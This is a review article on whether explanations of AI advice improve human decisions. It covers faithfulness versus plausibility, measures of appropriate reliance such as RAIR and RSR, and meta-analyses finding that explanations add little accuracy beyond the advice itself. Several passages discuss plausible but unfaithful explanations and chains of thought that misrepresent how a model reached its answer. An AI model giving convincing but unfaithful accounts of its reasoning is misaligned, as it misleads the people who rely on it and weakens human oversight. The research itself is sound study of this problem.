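# Do Explanations of AI Reasoning Improve Human Decisions? The Gap Between Interpretability and Reliance

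## What explanations of AI advice are meant to do

Many AI systems give advice to a person who then makes the final decision. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of disease for a doctor deciding on treatment, or a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge deciding on bail. Designers often add an explanation to the advice, such as a highlighted region of a scan or a few sentences of reasons. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops these explanations. One of its main aims is to help people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Experimental results on whether explanations achieve this are mixed, partly because researchers have used the same names for different measures.

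Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a setting in which an AI makes a recommendation on one case and may explain it. A person then makes the final decision, using the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation. The person may also know things the AI does not. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that a clinician, for example, can observe the patient directly.

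Someone trying to name the small brown bird in a photograph might get help from an AI that labels it "song sparrow". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports an experiment on this kind of task, in which 274 participants named the bird, saw the AI's label, and could then change their answer. Bird identification is hard for laypeople, and apps such as Merlin already offer AI help with it.

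### Four forms of explanation

A *feature-based explanation* marks the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. For the sparrow photograph, it would be a coloured overlay, perhaps on the streaks of the breast or the branch behind the bird. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is a common way to compute such an overlay. It divides the image into patches, greys out random combinations of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, making the altered images closest to the original count more. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation. Casolin and colleagues used a related method, SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the label.

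An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases the AI has seen. In the bird experiment, these were the two training photographs whose internal representations in the network were closest to that of the new photograph. The researchers left off the species names because they would have added information that the coloured overlay didn't give, so participants had to judge by eye whether the birds were alike.

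A *rationale* is an explanation in ordinary language. For the sparrow it might read: "Heavy streaks on the breast meet in a dark central spot, which is typical of a song sparrow." A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. For the sparrow it would be longer and might include alternatives: "The bill is conical, so this is probably a sparrow or a finch. Lincoln's sparrow has streaks too, but finer ones. These are coarse, so this is a song sparrow." Casolin and colleagues tested neither form. A chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its label, even though it looks like one.

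### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose the label "song sparrow" depended on the branch, because most song sparrows in the training data sat on branches like it. Then the sentence about breast streaks is plausible but unfaithful. An overlay on the branch would be faithful, but a birdwatcher would find it odd and have good reason to doubt the label.

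Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the convincing explanation given with it shows the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers, but users would do better with them because the highlights look silly when the answer is wrong. Better decisions therefore do not show that an explanation was faithful.

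Faithfulness comes in degrees. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and LIME is designed only to match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. Language models write so fluently that it is easy to overlook when their explanations are unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default, but not necessarily faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. For that reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem.

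### Understanding, trust and reliance

*Interpretability* is how well people can understand an AI's behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which doesn't specify how to measure it. Experiments usually measure how well people can predict the AI's answers. Casolin and colleagues, for example, showed participants explanations for new photographs and asked which species the AI had suggested. They concede that someone can guess correctly without knowing why the AI gave that answer.

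*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who studied automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance means acting on the advice, which an experimenter can observe.

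Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that were meant to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that they followed the machine's prediction more often when it came with an explanation. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, then surveyed them about their trust in it, and found that the style of explanation made no difference. These results need not conflict if the first is treated as a finding about reliance and only the second as a finding about trust.

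People may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. They can also trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Relying more on AI advice improves decisions only if the advice is good. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong, while *overreliance* means accepting advice that is wrong. Measuring either takes care, because a person who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it.

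*Complementary performance* is a demanding standard because it requires a person and an AI together to do better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with an AI that explained its predictions, but the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. If accuracy were the only concern, it would have been better to use the AI alone.

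### The assumed chain

The hope behind explanations is a chain of cause and effect with four links:

1. The explanation conveys the AI's reasons.
2. The person understands those reasons.
3. The person can then tell good advice from bad.
4. Joint decisions improve.

In the sparrow example, the overlay highlights the branch because the label depended on it. The person sees this, concludes that a branch isn't a reason to call a bird a song sparrow, and rejects the label. Over many photographs, the person and the AI together make fewer mistakes.

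In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) stated a version of this chain as a hypothesis. They proposed that good and satisfying explanations let users form a good "mental model", or understanding of the system, which in turn lets them trust the AI appropriately and perform well with it. A similar scheme guided evaluation in the XAI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). Hoffman and colleagues used "satisfying" to mean how far users feel that they understand. Their version has no separate step for faithfulness, so a convincing but false explanation could pass the first test.

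A study may test one link in the chain, and readers may then take it as evidence for all four. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heat maps that explain a model's output, with and without an accompanying text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Truss and colleagues say the text may have produced an illusion of understanding. They left it to future work to measure whether people read the charts correctly, catch the model's errors or change which advice they follow, so a designer who wants better decisions still has to test most of the chain.

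Decisions can also improve without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The gain must have come from following right advice more often, and the paper cautions against interpreting it as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their average score.

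Guo and colleagues object that researchers mostly judge explanations by proxies: faithfulness, users' own reports, or users' ability to predict the AI's output. They would instead judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer cannot improve the decisions of an ideally rational person who sees both in full and knows how they relate statistically to the truth. The explanation contains no new information for that person. Real people fall short of that ideal, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to information they would otherwise miss or fail to use, as when an overlay highlights streaks in a photograph.

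### The original case for explanations

Proponents argue that explanations let people check AI advice against what they already know about the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI predicts flu and lists the symptoms behind the prediction, with sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Because the doctor knows medicine, he or she can accept or reject the prediction after seeing the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues describe the same hope, that users will become sceptical when an explanation does not "make sense".

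Explanations are also meant to expose a model's dependence on irrelevant cues, which accuracy scores can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on unseen posts. LIME showed that its answers depended on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version, which scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared explanations from the two versions, and most could pick the one that did better on the web pages, even though it had the lower newsgroup score.

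In another well-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to label images by their background. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with the influential parts of each image highlighted. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

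This is good evidence, though from a small group, that an explanation can convey a model's reasons and that people can understand them. It is weaker evidence that people can tell good advice from bad, because the students judged the classifier as a whole and were not asked which of its labels to accept. The classifier was right about eight of the ten pictures, so a student who rejected all its labels would have rejected mostly correct ones. The researchers had also planted a crude flaw, and the students had training in that kind of flaw.

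Another ground for optimism is that people use reasons to judge one another's advice. In experiments, people typically give an adviser's opinion less weight than would serve them best. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, one proposed cause is that they know their own justifications but not the adviser's. If so, it is largely rational to discount an opinion given without reasons, and adding reasons should make advice more useful. But *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* cites contrary evidence from Soll and Mannes, who found that people kept favouring their own estimates even without the cues they had based them on.

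Even if the account is right, it most directly predicts that people given reasons will take more advice. Whether the advice they take is correct more often depends on whether they can recognise a bad reason. Groups can do this on some problems. Fok and Weld point to maths puzzles, where one member with the correct answer can convince the others because they can check it. Few people could check a sparrow's label this way.

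Doshi-Velez and Kim argued more generally that people want things from an AI, such as fairness or safety, that they cannot specify completely in advance, so no test score can fully measure them. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound in these respects. Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that much of the field judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". In 2017 they proposed experiments with people instead, with experts doing the real task where possible and human-written explanations as a baseline, or with laypeople doing a simplified version of the task. They accepted tests without people mainly for methods that build on earlier human experiments.

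Engineers also use explanations to find out why a model fails and to repair it. An engineer can study many cases and then change the training data, while the birdwatcher with the sparrow photograph has one label to accept or reject. The newsgroup and husky tests resemble the engineer's job more than the birdwatcher's. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to people deciding with AI advice. They hold that an explanation that faithfully shows a model's reasoning may well be useful for debugging while doing little for someone who has to judge a single case. An explanation that has helped engineers therefore still needs to be tested with people who make those individual judgments.

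## How reliance on AI advice is measured

Suppose an AI labels a photograph "song sparrow" and a birdwatcher who has seen the label writes down the same answer. An experimenter who sees only that final answer cannot tell whether the advice influenced it, because the birdwatcher may have already recognised the bird. People and AIs often agree without any influence. For example, if a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer 54% of the time.

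A wrong final answer doesn't show whether AI advice caused the mistake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it after reading wrong AI advice. Another physician might have missed it even without the advice. Both physicians give the same final answer, but the advice harmed only the first one's patient.

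### The judge-advisor procedure

The usual remedy is to ask people for an answer before they see the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this procedure to research on advice between people, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" supplies an opinion. In an experiment on AI advice, the judge answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and then gives a final answer.

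Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three views in the literature on how to classify them. The traditional view ignores the first answer. The "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues and the "dominance" view of Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, both take it into account.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
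|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance (*a*) | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance (*b*) | beneficial over-reliance |
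| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance (*c*) | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance (*d*) | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Unusually, the dominance view uses "over-reliance" for any switch to the AI's answer, even a switch that helps.

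The traditional labels are least informative when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Someone who was right all along is counted as relying appropriately even if they never looked at the advice, and someone who was wrong all along is counted as overreliant even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude these cases, as does *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The four remaining combinations miss some effects of advice. For example, an AI that confirms a wrong answer may stop a person from reconsidering it.

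Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because people have already thought the case through when they see the advice, and they may be attached to their answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this made participants in their experiment less likely to accept advice. In many real decisions, people see the AI's answer from the start, so there is no first answer to record. Researchers can then try to estimate what a person would have answered alone, either from other people's unaided answers or with a statistical model of the person's behaviour.

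When a study records people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice, the simplest measure of reliance is the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.3. Both measures show how much people rely on the advice, regardless of whether it was right.

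### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use two rates that do take account of it. With the letters *a* to *d* standing for the number of cases of each kind in the table:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = *d* / (*c* + *d*)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of times people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of times they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

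The experiment that introduced the two rates shows why they need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted by LIME. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR did not clearly differ, at 71.9% without the highlights and 69.5% with them.

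Without highlights, people mostly kept their own answers whatever the AI advised. They switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which gives an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people rejected right advice almost as often. With highlights, they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so the gap grew from about 1.5 points to about 8. People may have become better at telling good advice from bad, but the change may also be chance, because each rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

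### The odds-ratio measures

Cabitza and colleagues start from the same four outcomes but want to measure how far an AI dominates the final decision, for better or worse. They use odds, meaning the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not. If *N* is the total number of cases with advice, including those where the person and the AI agreed, their two measures are:

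- Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [*a* / (*N* − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (*N* − *b*)]
- Automation bias = [*c* / (*N* − *c*)] ÷ [*d* / (*N* − *d*)]

The aversion ratio is above 1 when RAIR is below 0.5, meaning people keep a wrong answer more often than they switch to right advice. Automation bias is above 1 when RSR is below 0.5, meaning people abandon a right answer more often than they keep it.

Casolin and colleagues treat the two pairs of measures as equivalent and prefer RAIR and RSR because they are easier to interpret. The pairs match exactly only at that midpoint. Suppose people were initially wrong and the AI was right in 25 cases, and people switched to the AI's answer in 10 of them. RAIR is 0.40 however many other cases there were. The aversion ratio is 1.80 if the experiment had 40 cases in all and 1.59 if it had 100. Adding cases in which the person and the AI agree therefore changes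 the odds ratio even if people handle disagreement as before, so the ratio is harder to compare across experiments.

The same group has since developed further measures of influence. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) looked for effects beyond agreement with the AI. They found that people making decisions about MRI scans were strongly biased towards their own first answers. They also report that agreement scores missed differences of this kind between medical fields.

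### Pooled cases and averages over people

Researchers can compute RAIR and RSR by pooling every case in an experiment, as Schemmer and colleagues define them, or by averaging each person's rate. Casolin and colleagues use a small example to show why the choice matters. Two people each see two cases, and the AI is right in both. Each person's first answer is wrong in one case. One person keeps the wrong answer and the other switches to the AI's, so the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the person who switches had been wrong at first in both cases and switched both times, the pooled RAIR would rise to 2/3, although the two people's own rates would still be 0 and 1.

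Pooling gives more weight in RAIR to people who were often wrong at first, and more weight in RSR to people who were often right. Averaging over participants weights everyone equally, but each person's rate may be based on very few cases. In the bird experiment the AI was right in 7 of 12 cases, so someone who at first misidentified only one of those seven birds has a RAIR of either 0 or 1. The average is better for describing a typical person, while pooled rates are the ones to use for calculating how many correct answers the advice added or removed.

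Some people's scores also can't be averaged because they are zero divided by zero. A person whose first answer was never wrong when the AI was right has no RAIR, and one whose first answer was never right when the AI was wrong has no RSR. Casolin and colleagues enter 50% in such cases, as a value that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate, but this can shift the average. If 60 people have an average RSR of 90% and another ten have no relevant cases, entering 50% for those ten lowers the average to 84%. Leaving people out also has a drawback, since those without a RAIR are the ones who needed the AI's help least. Studies that average should report how many people were affected by their rule for missing scores.

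### Accepting more advice without judging it better

An explanation can change both rates at once, and the effect on accuracy then depends on how many cases of each kind there are. Suppose that in 25 cases the person is first wrong and the AI right, and in 15 cases the reverse. The net gain from advice is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers lost:

Net gain = RAIR × 25 − (1 − RSR) × 15

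Suppose a person starts with 25 wrong answers where the AI is right and 15 right answers where the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the 25 that the person corrects by following the AI, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the 15 that the person keeps. Without an explanation, RAIR is 0.40 and RSR is 0.90, so the person corrects 10 answers and loses 1.5, for a net gain of 8.5. With an explanation, RAIR rises to 0.60 and RSR falls to 0.70, so the person corrects 15 and loses 4.5, for a net gain of 10.5. If the person instead starts with 15 wrong answers and 25 right ones, and the rates stay the same, the explanation reduces the net gain from 3.5 to 1.5.

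| Correct answers in the 40 cases | AI right in 25, person first right in 15 | AI right in 15, person first right in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 15 | 25 |
| AI alone | 25 | 15 |
| Person with advice | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Person with advice and explanation | 25.5 | 26.5 |

The explanation raised acceptance of right advice from 40% to 60%, and of wrong advice from 10% to 30%. The gap stayed at 30 percentage points, so by that measure people became no better at telling good advice from bad. Measured by odds, they became worse, because the ratio of the odds of accepting right advice to the odds of accepting wrong advice fell from 6 to 3.5. Greater acceptance improved decisions when the AI was more accurate than the person and worsened them when it was less accurate.

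When the AI is more accurate than the person, greater acceptance of its advice can by itself produce complementary performance. In this example, people given advice score 23.5 without an explanation, below the AI's 25, and 25.5 with one. They could already tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they outscored the AI once they accepted more of the advice. If an experiment reported only final accuracy, the result would look like evidence that the explanation had improved their judgement.

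The gain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may be of this kind, because the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relationship between reliance and accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and people cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If they accept a random half of its advice, they will be right 50% of the time on average. If they accept 90%, they will be right 66% of the time. An intervention that raised acceptance from 50% to 90% would add 16 percentage points of accuracy without helping people spot errors. Such people cannot beat the AI on average, but they may do so by luck in a small sample. If the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and they accept its advice on seven, the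 chance is about 18%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two sources of error by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who also sees their first answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They then require this rational decision-maker to accept advice exactly as often as the real participants did when they disagreed with the AI. The resulting drop in performance is *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between the constrained decision-maker and the real participants is *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

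Telling people how accurate the AI is may help if they misjudge how much to rely on it, but if they struggle to tell right advice from wrong, they may need better incentives or a better display of the information. This distinction also resolves a puzzle that Guo and colleagues point out. Teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people accept too little advice, yet researchers may attribute most of the errors in the same experiments to accepting wrong advice. Both can be true if people accept too little advice overall and choose badly which advice to accept.

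### Grading the outcome or the strategy

RAIR and RSR grade each decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance* and object that it can't be applied until the outcome is known and that it can give opposite results for identical decisions. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two loan applications with the same details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, accepting the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

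Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the AI is expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts one of the AI's rare wrong answers, this is overreliance by the outcome-graded standard, even though most people would call the decision sensible.

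How well a person can expect to do with AI advice depends on what they know. Someone who knows only how accurate they and the AI have been overall should always follow whichever is more accurate, so the pair can't do better than that one alone. Schemmer and colleagues recommend the same when the AI's errors are random, because the person then has no way to tell which advice is wrong. To do better, a person needs information about the particular case. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who leave a camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it fails. Someone might also know that an AI's positive results are almost always right and check only the negative ones.

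A high score for outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld describe an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, though its users can always tell when it is right. Two users, who are 80% and 50% accurate alone, accept every right answer and otherwise decide for themselves. Both therefore rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the first ends up 82% accurate and the second 55%.

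The strategy-graded standard is fairer to the person deciding, but it is harder to use in an experiment. Outcome grading requires only the correct answers, whereas strategy grading requires an estimate of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given what the person could know. Guo and colleagues' framework is one way to estimate this from data. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a reasonable strategy can also go wrong in practice if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI.

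### When the AI is much better than the person

An AI that is right 99.999% of the time makes one mistake in 100,000 yes-or-no decisions. A person who overrides 1% of its advice does so 1,000 times, and at least 999 of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues show that even if an AI is only 90% accurate, people who accept less than 80% of its advice must do worse than the AI alone, whichever answers they override. This is because they override more than 20% of its answers when only 10% are wrong.

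Researchers disagree about whether following such a system every time is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis say it isn't, because people who accept everything are merely complying. By the strategy-graded standard, it can be appropriate if the person has no reason to think the case is an exception. The answer should depend on the person's role. If the only aim is accuracy, following the AI is the right policy. If an organisation employs someone to catch the AI's errors, and that person always follows the AI, they catch none and the organisation should not count them as a safeguard. Fok and Weld similarly doubt that people provide meaningful oversight when explanations have led them to trust the AI blindly. They add that where rules require a human decision-maker, matching the AI's accuracy may be a sensible goal in itself.

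A very accurate AI also makes RSR hard to estimate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then the person will be initially right and the AI wrong in only about six of 1,000 decisions. Experimenters can collect more of these cases by choosing tasks on which the AI errs more often. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong. This provides enough errors to study, but the level of caution that suits such a sample would be excessive in ordinary use.

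### What researchers measure in practice

For their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common measure. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance. Twenty used a procedure with more than one step, in which participants usually gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Measurement in the wider field is probably less careful, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

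Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. The review's formula for overreliance divides the number of times people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice by the number of all initial disagreements between the person and the AI. In the worked example with the more accurate AI, this gives 4% without an explanation and 11% with one. Dividing instead by the number of cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, as RSR does, gives 10% and 30%. Readers comparing overreliance figures from two studies therefore need to check the denominators.

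The participants and tasks limit the evidence too. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and 45% set tasks outside their participants' expertise. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Most of the measures assume that a question has one right answer and that a person either accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found little work on measuring reliance on generative AI, where there may be no single correct output and people can adopt part of what the AI produces.

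Many of the studies also asked people to rate their trust or confidence. These ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do, because a rating of the whole system cannot show whether someone accepted the right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that reliance also depends on time pressure, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own judgement.

Trust ratings correlate only moderately with how much people rely on advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust questionnaire scores correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less trust.

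In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as expected if trust makes people accept both right and wrong advice. The highlights raised RAIR by nine points, but average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without them and 4.40 with them. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that people's decisions had changed.

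## What explanations add to AI advice on average

Researchers have compared how well people do with explained AI advice to how well they do with no help or with the same advice alone. Only the second comparison shows what the explanation adds, since people may do better than they would with no help simply because the AI is good at the task.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used both baselines in one experiment. They asked 300 people to make 50 predictions each about either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it. The rule named a few facts about the person being judged that were enough to produce the AI's prediction, whatever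 the other facts were.

On the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations were clearly more accurate than people who worked alone. People who saw only the predictions also did better than those without help, and adding the explanatory rule made no significant difference. Without the predictions-only group, readers might have attributed the improvement to the explanations. On the reoffending task, no group clearly outperformed another. The AI's advice could help less there, because the AI was about 69% accurate and people working alone already scored about 64%. Across both tasks, only 14 of the 200 people who received advice were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

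### The pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people did classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong, and saw the explanation while they were deciding. Haag left out experiments in which the same people were tested under several conditions, because practice could have improved their later scores. The comparison between AI advice with explanations and no help covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison between AI advice with and without explanations covered 7,706.

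Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed every result as a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On that scale, 0.52 equals nearly six points, and 0.09 equals about one point, or one more correct answer in 100 decisions. Even the top of the second interval, 0.16, would be less than two points.

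The results varied more than chance would produce. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, was 86% for the comparison with no help and 50% for the comparison with advice alone. When Haag removed five unusual estimates from the 68 in the second comparison, I² fell to 15% and the average effect was still only 0.10. Outside a few unusual conditions, the results were fairly consistent across studies, and explanations added little accuracy on average.

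### Study quality and type of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers issues such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they reported results selectively. Compared with advice alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) no longer excluded zero.

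Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09. Studies with a high risk of bias reported larger effects, but only four of the 33 studies were in that group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies reported the larger effects.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Compared with advice alone, feature-based explanations had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) and example-based explanations 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27). Counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, had an effect of −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the feature-based interval lies entirely above zero, but the other two are wide enough to include 0.11, so these results don't show that feature-based explanations work better than the others.

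The top-ranked type of explanation also changed within two years as researchers published more studies. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a smaller version of the analysis, found average effects of 0.18 for example-based explanations, 0.17 for counterfactual ones and 0.06 for feature-based ones.

### Earlier and broader syntheses

The first meta-analysis of this question, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), had much less data. It found nine suitable articles, and only 11 experimental groups, with 999 observations, allowed a comparison between advice with explanations and advice alone.

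| Synthesis | Articles | Explained advice compared with no help | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate of what explanations add has barely changed, but the interval around it has narrowed. The three analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. They also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) counted displays of the AI's confidence, such as "85% sure", as explanations, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation.

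Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. Their analysis covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, which yielded 370 effect sizes because one experiment can have several conditions or measures. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23).

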